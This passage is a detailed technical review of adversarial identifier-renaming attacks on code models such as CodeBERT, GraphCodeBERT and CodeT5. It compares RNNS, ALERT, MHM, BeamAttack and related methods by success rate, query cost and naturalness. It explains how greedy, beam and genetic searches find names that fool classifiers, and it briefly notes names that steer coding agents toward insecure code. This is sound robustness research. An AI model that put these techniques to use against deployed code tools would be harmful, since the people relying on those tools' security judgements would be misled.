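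RNNS changed the length of variable names by an average of 2.0 to 2.5 characters on every model, compared with 3.4 to 6.8 for MHM. ALERT usually changed the length by less than 1.5 characters, but by more than four when it attacked CodeT5 on the three problem-classification sets. In one Java program where all three attacks succeeded, RNNS changed only `b` to `h`. ALERT changed `a` to `MATRIX` and `b` to `DAYS`, and MHM renamed five variables, one of them to `number_array`.

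### Does the search point help?

RNNS differs from ALERT in how it ranks variables, which candidate names it uses, and how it searches them, so the main comparison can't show which change raised the success rate. Wen and colleagues' benchmark can't show this either, because its version of RNNS leaves out the search point.

The preprint does include a direct test. Zhang and colleagues ran three versions of RNNS that differ only in how they choose the search point. One searches around the current best name and ignores the step. Another adds the latest step in full, and the third adds the smoothed step. These are the averages over all 18 models:

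| Search point | ASR | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Current best name | 67.74% | 795 |
| Best name plus latest step | 68.21% | 784 |
| Best name plus smoothed step | 68.17% | 734 |

Adding the smoothed step raised the average success rate by less than half a percentage point. It improved the result on ten models and worsened it on eight, and every change was smaller than three points. Zhang and colleagues call the smoothed version the best of the three, but these success rates give little reason to prefer it.

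More than three quarters of the 8% saving in queries comes from two models. On CodeT5's vulnerability detector, the smoothed version used 344 queries and the other two used 891 and 892, although all three succeeded about 89% of the time. On CodeBERT's clone detector, the counts were 666, 967 and 964. Across the other 16 models, the smoothed step saved only 2% compared with searching around the best name. A real benefit of smoothing should probably have appeared on more models, so something else may have caused the two large gaps.

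The step may matter so little because the formula keeps the search point close to the current best name. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a smoothed step that starts at zero, the 60 names around that point will often be much the same with or without the step.

This test does not show whether nearest-neighbour search is useful, because all three versions use it. A simple baseline would keep RNNS's pool, ranking and limits but draw 60 names at random in every round. If it did as well, the large pool of real names would explain RNNS's performance.

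### Removing the limits

Zhang and colleagues also removed the limits on similarity and length. The success rate rose on all 18 models, by 6.8 percentage points on average, which is many times the effect of the smoothed step. The gains ranged from 1.74 points for CodeBERT on C1000 to 18.35 points for CodeBERT on authorship attribution. (The text of the paper gives a maximum of 8.35 points, which looks like 18.35 with the first digit missing.)

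Removing the limits produced the largest gain on the authorship model, which RNNS then fooled on 100 of 109 files instead of 80. It also needed only 448 queries instead of 1,030, so the limits had evidently been excluding names that worked quickly. The unlimited version used fewer queries on 14 of the 18 models.

Because Zhang and colleagues removed both limits together, the results don't show whether dissimilar names or long ones made the difference. Long names could have an advantage that has little to do with their meaning, since they split into more sub-tokens.

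### Other searches through the same pool

Zhang and colleagues also gave RNNS's pool to two attacks designed for text. One uses particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a group of altered programs and moves each one towards the best versions that it and the group have found so far. The other uses locality-sensitive hashing, which puts similar vectors into the same bucket so the attack can test a few examples from each bucket instead of all of them. All three victims were CodeBERT models.

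| Task | RNNS | Particle swarm | Hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 69.18%, 588 | 63.63%, 3,945 | 26.62%, 322 |
| Authorship attribution | 73.39%, 1,030 | 52.29%, 4,350 | 19.26%, 459 |
| Java250 | 75.12%, 816 | 47.30%, 5,076 | 31.58%, 397 |

Particle swarm used between four and seven times as many queries as RNNS but succeeded less often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that searching combinations of names is inefficient when each variable has so many candidate names. They add that renaming a variable usually changes a program's meaning less than replacing a word changes a sentence's.

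Hashing used about half as many queries as RNNS, but its success rate was 43 to 54 points lower. Zhang and colleagues think the names that fool the model may be unevenly spread among the buckets, in which case a few examples from each bucket would miss many of them.

These results show that a large pool is not enough by itself, because all three attacks had the same names and RNNS performed much better than the other two. This is better evidence for RNNS's search than the comparison with ALERT. However, the other two attacks came from work on text, where each word has far fewer possible replacements, so the results don't show that RNNS would beat a simple random sample of names.

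### Where the method falls short

Zhang and colleagues warn that a small or uniform pool of names can lower the search's success rate. An attacker without a good sample of similar programs might have only such a pool. Zhang and colleagues also had to choose several settings by hand, including $\alpha$ and the number of rounds, which they picked after only small trials.

Like the greedy attacks, RNNS doesn't return to an earlier point and search in another direction, even when a new set of names makes the model more confident in the correct label. Zhang and colleagues expect that going back might raise the success rate but would probably take more queries.

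RNNS also works poorly when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Against CodeBERT on authorship attribution, it made the model assign 73.39% of files to a wrong programmer. When the attacker specified which wrong programmer the model had to predict, the attack succeeded on only 6.4% of files, or about seven out of 109. With 66 possible authors, lowering confidence in the right one does little to determine which of the others the model will predict. Vulnerability detection has only one wrong label, so the two goals are the same.

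## How much does the source of names change success, cost and naturalness?

Wen and colleagues' benchmark runs the same searches with names from three sources, so unlike a comparison of RNNS with ALERT, it can show how much the names alone matter. The names are random strings, *token-filtered* names (a masked language model's suggestions, chosen for similarity to the old name) and *code-filtered* names (suggestions chosen for how little they change the embedding of the whole program).

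The table shows Wen and colleagues' results for greedy search, averaged over CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. It gives queries as multiples of the count for random strings because the unit of the benchmark's query counts is uncertain.

| Task | Random strings: ASR | Token-filtered: ASR, queries | Code-filtered: ASR, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 50.61% | 52.07%, 6.5× | 62.83%, 8.4× |
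| Clone detection | 3.72% | 15.16%, 3.4× | 11.77%, 4.8× |
| Problem classification | 58.98% | 52.15%, 3.5× | 63.19%, 5.8× |
| Vulnerability detection | 69.41% | 61.19%, 2.9× | 66.14%, 3.4× |
| Average | 45.68% | 45.14%, 4.1× | 50.98%, 5.6× |

On average, random strings succeeded as often as token-filtered names with about a quarter of the queries, and code-filtered names had a success rate five to six points higher than either. Results varied widely between tasks. Random strings had the highest success rate on vulnerability detection and beat token-filtered names by almost seven points on problem classification, but they hardly ever succeeded on clone detection. On authorship, code-filtered names succeeded on about 11 more programs per model than token-filtered names.

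The search method usually affects success more than the source of names. Wen and colleagues' baseline, random search with random strings, succeeded on 26.19% of programs, and switching to greedy search added 19 points. The exception is clone detection, where greedy search raised the success of random strings only from 2.35% to 3.72%, and switching to token-filtered names added another 11 points.

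Wen and colleagues report that the source of names has its largest effect, 42.92 points, on authorship. But that figure comes from the benchmark's CodeAttack search, which limits how far a replacement may change the program and so probably rejects most random strings. Under greedy search, which has no such limit, the same comparison gives a gap of 12 points.

### Why random strings need so few queries

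On clone detection, the benchmark's greedy search had less than a third as many random strings as token-filtered names to try per variable, unless it stops early for some reason other than success. A failed attack tries every name on its list, and over 96% of the random-string attacks failed, so their query count is close to the number needed to try every string. That count was still less than a third of the count for token-filtered names, even though 15% of the token-filtered attacks succeeded and could stop early. Ranking the variables takes the same number of queries in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference.

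The low query count therefore reflects the short list of random strings, and is weak evidence of how quickly a random string fools a model. The short list also makes the success of random strings on the other tasks more striking. They might have come out ahead on average with a list as long as the token-filtered one.

A short list of names can take more queries per success than a long one. Over all tasks, token-filtered names took about four times as many queries per success as random strings. On clone detection, they took 16% fewer, because nearly all the queries used on random strings went to failed attacks.

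### Why clone detection is different

Wen and colleagues suggest that code models rely more on character-level information, and less on the code's meaning, in clone detection than in other tasks. This explanation fits the results poorly, because the token filter compares embeddings rather than spelling, and random strings, which change a name's characters the most, did worst.

(The conclusion of their paper has the code filter winning on clone detection. In their table, token-filtered names did better on that task under all seven searches, and their discussion of the table agrees.)

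The structure of the task may be a better explanation. A clone detector compares two methods, and the attack usually changes only the first, as in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*. To make two unrelated methods look alike, the attacker needs names related to the second method's purpose. For instance, `url` might make a method that copies a file look more like one that downloads a page. A random string wouldn't help with this. It could still make two true clones look different, but the detector may recognise those by the library functions they call. If this explanation is right, random strings should fail mainly on non-clones, which could be tested by measuring success separately for clones and non-clones.

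Other experiments support the distinction between a random string and a real name in the wrong place. Du and colleagues tested WIR-Random, which ranks variables much as ALERT does but picks candidate names at random. Both attacks had 30 candidates per variable. Against CodeBERT's clone detector, WIR-Random succeeded on 35.00% of pairs with 248 queries, while ALERT succeeded on 14.48% with 2,264. A weaker search is unlikely to explain ALERT's lower success, because ALERT also has a genetic algorithm as a fallback.

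Two papers allow a similar comparison for MHM. Yang and colleagues' MHM-NS used ALERT's names, while Zhang and colleagues ran MHM with its own collection of names. On two tasks, the CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT victims have exactly the same accuracy in both papers, so they are probably the same models.

| Victim model | MHM with ALERT's names | MHM with its own names |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, clone detection | 20.05% | 39.66% |
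| GraphCodeBERT, clone detection | 3.42% | 9.58% |
| CodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 35.66% | 50.51% |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 55.17% | 75.19% |

Using its own names raised MHM's success rate by 6 to 20 points. The two teams may have run MHM with different settings, but their success rates for ALERT on these four models differ by less than three points, so the experiments seem comparable. On clone detection, MHM's success rate roughly doubled or tripled with its own names, whereas random strings in the benchmark did much worse than token-filtered names.

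The choice of names also matters for newer systems. In *NameTrap* (2026), names chosen to steer six coding agents towards insecure code succeeded 31.1% of the time on average, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones.

### Better names, or more of them?

The code filter keeps up to 90 names per variable, compared with 30 for the token filter, so its higher success rate might have little to do with how it chooses names.

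The query counts suggest that the lists differed by less than three to one in practice. Most attacks on clone detectors failed with either filter, so the counts for that task are again close to the number of queries needed to try every name. Code-filtered names took 1.41 times as many queries as token-filtered ones. Each count includes a fixed number of queries for ranking, which can't exceed the total count for random strings. Subtracting that total from both counts raises the ratio to 1.58, so the code-filtered lists were probably about one and a half times as long. Both limits are maximums, and removing duplicates and invalid names may have shortened the lists by different amounts.

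Even that difference could be enough to explain the gain. With token-filtered names, greedy search failed on 54.86% of programs. Suppose that names work or fail independently and that all programs are equally easy to attack. A list one and a half times as long would then fail on

$$0.5486^{1.5} \approx 0.41$$

of them, which is a success rate of 59%. Real programs differ, and some resist every name on any list, so the true gain from a longer list would be smaller. But code-filtered names reached only 50.98%, well below this ceiling.

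MHM's results in the benchmark also fit this explanation. MHM samples names from the list instead of trying them all, so it should benefit less from a longer list and more from a better one. Its average success rate was 38.00% with token-filtered names and 37.16% with code-filtered ones. The evidence is weak, because MHM draws so many samples that it may cover most of either list.

However, some evidence suggests that extra names stop helping beyond a certain point. In tests of the Strike attack on CodeBERT's clone detector with 10 to 50 names per identifier, success levelled off at around 30 names while queries kept rising. If the benchmark's attacks behaved the same way, extra names would explain little of the difference in success. But Strike changes the program's structure before it renames anything, and clone detection is the one task where code-filtered names did worse than token-filtered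 ones. The code filter had the longer list, so it must have chosen less effective names for that task.

Applying both filters to the same suggestions, keeping 30 names and then 90 with each, could separate the two explanations. If the code filter still did better when both kept 30, its choice of names would explain the advantage. The test should also include random samples of 30 and 90 names from the same suggestions, because both filters favour names that the pretrained model treats as similar in some way, and an unfiltered sample might do better than either.

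Code-filtered names succeeded more often than token-filtered names, but each additional success took about three times as many queries as the average success had. Wen and colleagues give 1.38 as the largest ratio of the two filters' query counts, but that is the ratio of the averages. On problem classification, the ratio is 1.65.

### Borrowing names from other programs

An attacker can also take names from programs that resemble the target program. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) introduced CODA, an attack that samples 256 programs and keeps the 64 most similar to the target. It replaces all identifiers with a placeholder before measuring similarity, so only the rest of the code counts. It then uses FastText, a word-embedding method, to compare the identifiers in those 64 programs with the target's, and tries the most similar pairs first.

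Across five tasks, CODA's attacks on CodeBERT succeeded on an average of 73.04% of programs, compared with 38.48% for ALERT, and used 79% fewer queries. CODA also rewrites loops, branches and calculations, so we can't tell from these results how much the borrowed names contributed.

Strike takes names from the *least* similar programs in its sample, then keeps the 30 closest to each old name by FastText similarity. Without its structural changes, it averaged a 53.23% success rate against CodeGPT over three tasks, while ALERT averaged 38.29%. The names may not explain the whole gap, because Strike also uses a different search and renames functions as well as variables. But CODA and Strike choose their source programs in opposite ways and both beat ALERT, so it is doubtful that the similarity of the source program matters much. Perhaps the advantage comes from using real names that a masked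 language model would not have predicted.

### Do the new names look natural?

An attacker who wants to get a program past a human reviewer can't use a strange variable name like `IXSfZ`. Tests with such names can still reveal a weakness in a model, but they show less about how it handles the code programmers write.

Wen and colleagues asked three developers, each with more than five years' experience, to rate renamed programs from the authorship task. Each developer gave a program 0 if it contained unnatural names, 1 if it was hard to judge, and 2 if it looked natural. Wen and colleagues converted the scores into a detection rate, which is higher for less natural code.

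| Source of names | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 97.22% | 97.22% | 100.00% |
| Token-filtered | 9.72% | 7.64% | 6.25% |
| Code-filtered | 34.72% | 20.83% | 27.78% |

An uncertain answer appears to count as half, so these rates aren't exactly the share of programs that a developer flagged. The percentages fit a sample of 72 programs per source. For example, 7.64% is 5.5 out of 72.

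Three people are too few for a precise estimate, but all three put the sources in the same order, and the gap between random strings and the rest is too large to be chance. Code-filtered names were detected roughly three to four times as often as token-filtered ones. The longer list may explain this too, since the extra names come from further down the masked model's predictions.

The study covers only Python programs from a coding contest, where programmers write quickly and often use very short names. Developers might judge the same names unnatural more often in a large shared project. Wen and colleagues also give no detection rate for unmodified programs. If developers found 5% of ordinary contest code unnatural, token-filtered names would be almost undetectable.

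Yang and colleagues' study had four participants, none of them authors, each with at least four years of programming experience. Each participant rated renamed versions of 100 C functions from the vulnerability task. They saw the original and renamed versions side by side, with the changed variables highlighted, and scored from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the new name looked natural and preserved the original meaning. They didn't know which attack had produced each version.

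ALERT's programs averaged 3.95 for naturalness. The paper gives two different averages for MHM's programs, 2.18 and 1.86, one in its introduction and the other in its results section, but the gap is about two points either way. MHM-NS, which uses the same candidate names as ALERT, scored only slightly below it, so ALERT's advantage over MHM comes almost entirely from those names rather than from its search.

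The choice of functions probably helped the scores. Yang and colleagues used only functions of up to 200 tokens on which all three attacks had fooled the model and each had renamed at least one variable. A short function that is easy to attack may need only one new name, while a harder one may need several slightly odd names.

In *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 gave much harsher ratings, also from 1 to 5, to successful attacks on three models and three tasks. ALERT averaged 1.94, MHM 1.16 and WIR-Random 1.18. One attack that scored 2 changed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace`, the kind of near-word that can result from replacing a name piece by piece. It also renamed a method from `copy` to `create`, although the method still called a function for copying.

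GPT-4 and Yang and colleagues' participants both rated ALERT's names as more natural than MHM's, but their ratings differ on whether ALERT's names are natural at all. Yang and colleagues used only short functions on which every attack had succeeded, while Mu and colleagues used different programs without that restriction. Mu and colleagues' prompt also asked GPT-4 to work through each identifier's role in the program, which is closer to a careful code review than to a quick look at a highlighted name. Yang and colleagues' 3.95 is therefore better read as ALERT's score on short, easy functions than as its general score.

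Automatic measures of naturalness are less useful. Du and colleagues concluded that more successful attacks produce less natural code, using measures that included the cosine similarity of CodeBERT's embeddings before and after renaming. But ALERT uses a pretrained model's embeddings to choose its names, so a score based on CodeBERT's embeddings favours it.

Wen and colleagues' results also show no simple trade-off between success and naturalness, because the effect of using less natural names depended on the task. Compared with token-filtered names, random strings lost almost all naturalness and raised success by half a percentage point on average. Success rose eight points on vulnerability detection but fell 11 on clone detection.

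### Did the pool give RNNS its lead?

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, RNNS beat ALERT by 18 percentage points on average. But in the benchmark, where both draw on the same names, RNNS was only less than one point ahead of plain greedy search with either kind of filtered names, and 0.06 points behind with random strings. ALERT's full method, which adds the genetic algorithm, beat RNNS by about two points with either kind of filtered names.

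The benchmark's version of RNNS leaves out both the large pool of real names and the nearest-neighbour search, so we can't tell from the near tie which of the two produced the lead.

Even the full version of RNNS would probably have tied with greedy search in this test, because greedy search can try all 30 names on the list. A method for choosing which names to try helps only when the list is too long to test in full.

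Other results suggest that the pool of candidate names matters a good deal. MHM gained up to 20 points when it could use its own names instead of ALERT's, a gain about as large as RNNS's average lead. RNNS also did better without limits on which names it could use.

Particle swarm and hashing both did worse than RNNS with the same pool of names, so a wide choice isn't enough by itself. RNNS also tries up to 360 names for each variable, far more than ALERT's greedy stage usually does, so some of its lead may come from testing more names.

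RNNS most likely needed both a large pool of names and a search that could test many of them. Choosing neighbours of the best name so far may also have helped.

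## When does greedy search miss, and what do costlier searches add?

A greedy attack chooses each new name without accounting for the names it will choose later, so it can keep one that works best at first but does not lead to a successful attack. In an invented example, a program has two variables, `lo` and `hi`, and the victim model has two labels. The model starts with a confidence of 0.90 in the correct label, and the attack succeeds once that confidence falls below 0.50.

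| New name for `lo` | Confidence after renaming `lo` | Best new name for `hi` | Confidence after renaming both |
|---|---|---|---|
| `first` | 0.60 | `end` | 0.52 |
| `start` | 0.65 | `end` | 0.40 |

Greedy search keeps `first` and then tries every name for `hi`. The best one gives 0.52, and the attack fails because it has no variables left to rename. If the search had kept `start`, the attack would have succeeded.

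This can happen only if the names interact. Suppose that each name shifted the model's score for the correct label by a fixed amount $d_v$, whatever the other variables were called:

$$s(n_1, \dots, n_V) = s_0 + \sum_{v} d_v(n_v).$$

The best name for a variable would then be the best whatever the other variables were called, and greedy search would always find the most damaging renaming. In the table, though, `first` beats `start` by 0.05 when `hi` keeps its name but loses by 0.12 when `hi` becomes `end`. Perhaps `start` and `end` often appear together in training programs with the other label.

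Papers on these attacks usually call such a failure a *local optimum*, but strictly that term means a program in which no single renaming would lower the model's confidence. The program with `first` and `end` isn't one, because changing `first` to `start` would lower the confidence to 0.40. Greedy search misses this change only because it never renames `lo` a second time.

Several small changes to the search would fix this example. Beam search of width 2 keeps both `first` and `start` after the first variable, tries the names for `hi` with each, and finds the 0.40. With $K$ candidates per variable and a beam of width $B$, it tests at most

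$$K + BK(V-1)$$

renamed programs, which is 90 here for 30 candidates, against 60 for greedy search. A second greedy pass would also work. With `end` in place, the attack would return to `lo` and reach `start` within 30 more queries. Even the order could decide the matter, since an attack that began with `hi` and kept `end` would have found `start` next.

None of these is guaranteed to work. A beam of two fails if `start` ranks third after the first variable is renamed, and a second pass fails at a true local optimum, where two names have to change together. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* describes Strike, an attack that makes the best renaming still available even when that raises the model's confidence, because doing so may lead to better combinations later. Strike would still miss the example because it renames each variable only once.

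### ALERT's genetic stage

When its greedy stage fails on a program, ALERT runs a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps a *population* of possible renamings, recombines and alters them at random, and retains the best. Each renaming is a *chromosome*, a list that gives every variable a name. For the example above, ⟨`lo`: `first`, `hi`: `hi`⟩ renames `lo` and leaves `hi` unchanged.

Yang and colleagues build the first population from the greedy stage's results. The population has one chromosome for each variable, which renames only that variable and uses the name greedy search chose for it. The example would start with two chromosomes, one with `first` and one with `end`.

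In each round, ALERT produces 64 new chromosomes. It makes each by *crossover* with probability 0.7 and by *mutation* otherwise. Crossover cuts two chromosomes at the same random position and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. Mutation picks one variable at random and gives it a random name from its candidate list. The *fitness* of a chromosome is the drop in confidence it causes,

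$$\text{fitness} = M(x)[y] - M(x')[y],$$

where $x$ is the original program and $x'$ the renamed one. ALERT then pools old and new chromosomes and keeps the fittest, as many as the program has variables.

In the example, crossover can combine `first` with `end`, but that only recreates the program that greedy search ended with. It can't produce `start`, because neither parent contains it, but mutation can. If a chromosome already has `end`, a mutation has a one in two chance of choosing `lo` and then a one in 30 chance of drawing `start`, or one in 60 overall. ALERT runs five rounds per variable, with a minimum of ten, so it would produce 640 chromosomes here, about 190 of them by mutation. It would probably succeed, though a second greedy pass would have taken at most 30 queries.

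If every new chromosome needs a query, the genetic stage can use up to $320V$ queries on a program with $V \ge 2$ variables, more than ten times the $30V$ greedy search uses to try 30 names per variable. For a program with one variable, the genetic stage can't find anything new because greedy search has already tried every name on the list.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, adding a genetic search after the greedy one raised the average success rate from 34.30% to 39.06% on CodeBERT and from 42.17% to 48.79% on GraphCodeBERT. On vulnerability detection, the task with the most reliable figures, it added 4.20 points on CodeBERT and 4.97 on GraphCodeBERT. The largest gain was 14.68 points, for authorship attribution on GraphCodeBERT, but that is only 16 of 109 programs. The smallest was 1.21 points, for clone detection on the same model.

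ALERT's full method used about 2.9 times as many queries as its greedy stage alone, based on the query savings over MHM-NS that Yang and colleagues report for each. By a rough calculation over both models, each success the genetic stage added took about 13 times as many queries as the average greedy success. A developer testing their own model may accept the extra queries, but an attacker with a query limit could get more successes by moving on to another program.

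Query limits can make these attacks much less successful. Sun and colleagues allowed ALERT, RNNS and WIR-Random only 300 queries per program, with and without AdvSel, their filter that removes unpromising names. The filter raised average success by 4.71% to 55.09%, so the unfiltered attacks must often have run out of queries on programs where they could have succeeded.

### Seven searches with the same names

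Wen and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm as a search in its own right, alongside greedy search and five others, with the same candidate names for each. The table shows five of the seven, all with token-filtered names. (The other two, RNNS and PWVS, came within a point of greedy search.)

| Search | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 | Average ASR | Queries relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
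| Greedy | 40.42% | 40.44% | 54.56% | 45.14% | 1.0 |
| Beam, width 2 | 40.87% | 42.02% | 55.40% | 46.10% | 1.8 |
| CodeAttack | 41.94% | 41.34% | 54.83% | 46.03% | 5.4 |
| MHM | 30.08% | 34.81% | 49.10% | 38.00% | 7.1 |
| Genetic | 40.33% | 52.88% | 54.63% | 49.28% | 6.2 |

The genetic algorithm had the highest average success rate, four points above greedy search, but used 6.2 times as many queries. Wen and colleagues call the genetic algorithm the most effective search but still recommend greedy search when the number of queries matters.

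Nearly all of that four-point gain comes from GraphCodeBERT. Against its vulnerability detector, for example, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 75.90% of functions and greedy search on 58.02%. On CodeBERT and CodeT5, the two searches tied on average, although results for single tasks differed widely. Against CodeBERT's vulnerability detector, greedy search succeeded on 54.58% of functions and the genetic algorithm on 41.08%.

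A genetic algorithm can do worse than greedy search despite using far more queries, because it samples names at random and may never draw the one that works. Greedy search tries every name for every variable at least once. ALERT avoids this problem by running greedy search first. Random sampling still doesn't explain why the result reverses between two such similar models, and the differences are too large to be noise on a test set of this size.

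Beam search gained one point but used 1.8 times as many queries. If most of greedy search's failures were near misses like the one with `first` and `start`, keeping a second candidate in the beam should have turned more of them into successes. Either the right name for the first renaming usually ranks below second, or the programs on which greedy search fails need several unpromising changes at once.

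Choosing better names raised success with fewer queries than using a better search. Greedy search with code-filtered names had a 50.98% success rate, compared with 49.28% for the genetic algorithm with token-filtered names, and used less than a quarter as many queries. However, developers spotted code-filtered names more often.

### Does a pair of searches beat ALERT by eight points?

Wen and colleagues also combined searches in pairs, and they mainly recommend RNNS with the genetic algorithm. The benchmark's version of RNNS, used here, lacks the large pool of names. The combination succeeded on 56.17% of programs with token-filtered names, 8.39 percentage points above ALERT, and on 61.41% with code-filtered names, 8.03 points above ALERT.

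The new pairs and ALERT may not be directly comparable. Each pair runs its two searches separately, and neither reuses the other's results, so a program presumably counts as a success if either search succeeds on it. ALERT is a single pipeline whose genetic stage starts from greedy search's results. It averages 47.78% in the benchmark, below the 49.28% of the genetic algorithm alone. If a success by either search had counted for ALERT too, its average could not have been lower than the genetic algorithm's.

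There is also little sign that the genetic algorithm pairs especially well with RNNS. With token-filtered names, it reached 56.10% when paired with beam search and 56.70% with CodeAttack. Beam search differs little from greedy search, so pairing the genetic algorithm with greedy search would probably also give about 56%, counted in the same way.

The benchmark's overlap figures point the same way. They appear to give, for each pair, the share of its combined successes that only one of the two searches found. On problem classification, the genetic algorithm alone found 14% of the programs that it or greedy search solved. Greedy search's 52.15% must then be the other 86%, which gives a combined total of

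$$\frac{52.15\%}{0.86} \approx 60.6\%.$$

The same calculation gives an average of about 55% across all four tasks, so most of the eight-point lead would disappear if both methods were counted the same way.

The benchmark's results for ALERT on problem classification are also inconsistent. ALERT's average success rate over the three models is 52.15%, exactly the same as greedy search's, which would mean that its genetic stage added no successes on any of them. But an example near the start of the same paper gives ALERT 60.47% against CodeBERT on this task, where greedy search has 49.50%. ALERT begins with greedy search and can't lose its successes, so an 11-point gain on one model would have raised its average above greedy search's. One of the two ALERT figures must be wrong, and if it is the average, ALERT's baseline is too low.

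Part of the largest lead that Wen and colleagues report over ALERT, 22.57 points, comes from the names used. The figure matches the difference between their pair with code-filtered names (74.64% on authorship) and ALERT with token-filtered names (52.07%). When both use code-filtered names, the lead is 11.20 points. They give no query counts for the pairs. Running RNNS and the genetic algorithm on every program would take about 7.3 times as many queries as greedy search.

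The pairs are more useful for measuring how much greedy search misses, because every success, whichever search found it, proves that a working renaming exists among the candidate names. The next table compares greedy search with the most successful pair on each task, using token-filtered names for both.

| Task | Greedy search | Best pair | Missed by greedy search, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 52.07% | 63.16% | 11 points |
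| Clone detection | 15.16% | 20.65% | 5 points |
| Problem classification | 52.15% | 61.45% | 9 points |
| Vulnerability detection | 61.19% | 82.29% | 21 points |

In more than half of greedy search's failures on a vulnerability detector, another combination of the same names would have worked. On clone detection, most failures persisted under every pair of searches, so trying other names or other kinds of change is more promising than searching more.

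MHM is the weakest of the seven searches, but it still helps when combined with beam search on vulnerability detection. Each succeeded on about 62% of functions alone, and together they reached 81.63% because each succeeded on many functions that the other missed. Wen and colleagues write that MHM finds more unique cases than the other searches in general. The results for authorship and problem classification don't fit that claim, since adding MHM to beam search raised success by only about one point.

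### Five attacks, and one that picks names at random

The benchmark compares searches using the same names, whereas Du and colleagues compared five complete attacks, each with its own names and search. They attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART (an encoder-decoder model of the same generation), fine-tuned for clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarization. In summarization, the model writes a short description of the code, and an attack succeeds if the description's BLEU score is zero, meaning that it shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

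| Attack | Source of changes | Average ASR | Queries per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | random names, sampled over many rounds | 57.83% | 1,614 |
| WIR-Random | random names, variables in ranked order | 38.77% | 213 |
| ACCENT | nearest names in word2vec space | 36.40% | 160 |
| ALERT | names predicted from context | 20.32% | 1,946 |
| StyleTransfer | rewritten statements, no renaming | 12.12% | 446 |

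WIR-Random ranks variables much as ALERT does, but it never revisits a variable and has no genetic algorithm as a fallback. It still succeeded almost twice as often as ALERT, with about a ninth of the queries. ALERT's list of natural names evidently lowered its success rate more than the genetic algorithm raised it.

Du and colleagues conclude that higher success usually takes more queries. The table supports this only weakly, since ALERT used the most queries but ranked fourth in success. Success can also lower the query count, because an attack stops once it succeeds. Every attack except StyleTransfer needed fewer queries on average for summarization, where the models were easiest to fool, than for either of the other tasks.

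The victim model can matter more than either the search or the names. In vulnerability detection, ALERT fooled Du and colleagues' CodeBERT on 4.23% of programs from OWASP Benchmark, a Java test suite on which the model is 98.70% accurate. On Devign, Yang and colleagues' CodeBERT is only 63.76% accurate, and ALERT fooled it on 53.62% of programs. A model that barely learned its task probably gets many answers right by a narrow margin, so a small change to the code is enough to make it wrong.

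### Names in `for` and `if` statements

All the rankings so far require querying the victim model. Du and colleagues looked for a ranking that needs no queries. They let MHM rename at most three identifiers in each program, all from one kind of statement, and measured how often it fooled CodeBERT.

| Where the identifiers come from | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
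| `for` | 26.05% | 18.40% | 35.14% |
| `if` | 23.37% | 21.07% | 32.40% |
| `try` | 23.89% | 15.24% | 30.77% |
| Method name and parameters | 17.90% | 19.81% | 88.81% |
| `throw` | 13.39% | 7.37% | 27.12% |
| `return` | 11.26% | 10.60% | 29.77% |

Names in `for` and `if` statements were among the best targets on the two classification tasks. Du and colleagues suggest that models for vulnerability detection may rely on `if` statements because programs often use them to check input, and some programs are vulnerable because that check is missing. In summarization, the best targets were mostly the method's name and parameters, as one would expect when the task is to describe what the method does.

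Some of the differences come from how many names a statement contains. When MHM could rename only one identifier, its clone-detection result was 16.11% in `for` statements and 11.08% in `return` statements. When it could rename three, the `for` result rose by ten points and the `return` result barely changed, presumably because few `return` statements have three names to change. The rows also cover different programs. Only 741 of the 4,000 clone-detection programs had identifiers in a `for` statement, and these may be longer and have more variables, which Du and colleagues found makes programs easier to attack. A fairer test would compare `for` and `return` within the same programs, with one renaming each.

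### BeamAttack

Du and colleagues used this finding to build BeamAttack, which groups a program's identifiers by the kind of statement they appear in and works through the groups in a fixed order. For clone detection, the order is `for`, `if`, `try`, method, `throw`, `return`, and then everything else. This ranking needs no queries at attack time, but deriving it took many attacks on CodeBERT.

Within a group, BeamAttack generates 30 candidate names for every identifier, without ranking the identifiers. It finds the most damaging name for each and keeps the best few programs from the current and previous rounds. It keeps two for clone detection, three for vulnerability detection and five for summarization. More important groups get more rounds. Because BeamAttack regenerates the candidates each time, they fit the names already in place.

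BeamAttack finishes with another beam search over the identifiers it has already renamed. In the example with `lo` and `hi`, this last pass would replace `first` with `start` and succeed, even if the beam had dropped `start` earlier.

In all 18 combinations of model, task and dataset, BeamAttack succeeded more often than ALERT, by about 21% in relative terms, and used 12% fewer queries on average. Against CodeBERT's clone detector, BeamAttack succeeded on 22.43% of pairs and ALERT on 14.48%. BeamAttack's fixed order came from three of the six datasets in this test, which may have helped it on those three, but it also beat ALERT on the other three.

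BeamAttack differs from ALERT in the order, the beam, the fresh candidates and the last pass, and these results don't show which of these changes accounts for the improvement. A wider beam gained only one point in Wen and colleagues' benchmark, so the other changes probably matter more. Running BeamAttack with the statement-type groups in random order would test whether statement types make a good ranking.

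### Learning from failed renamings

Greedy search discards most of its results. If all 30 names for a variable fail, it keeps only the best, although some of the other 29 might work well with later changes. *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (Huang, Sun and Yan, 2025) introduced ITGen, an attack that uses the results of failed renamings to choose the next ones.

ITGen uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best setting of something when each test takes a lot of time or resources. It fits a statistical model to all the results so far, then uses the model to predict the victim's confidence for any untested renaming and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. These predictions take computing time but no queries. The attack then queries the victim about renamings that look promising or informative, adds the results to its data, and refits the model.

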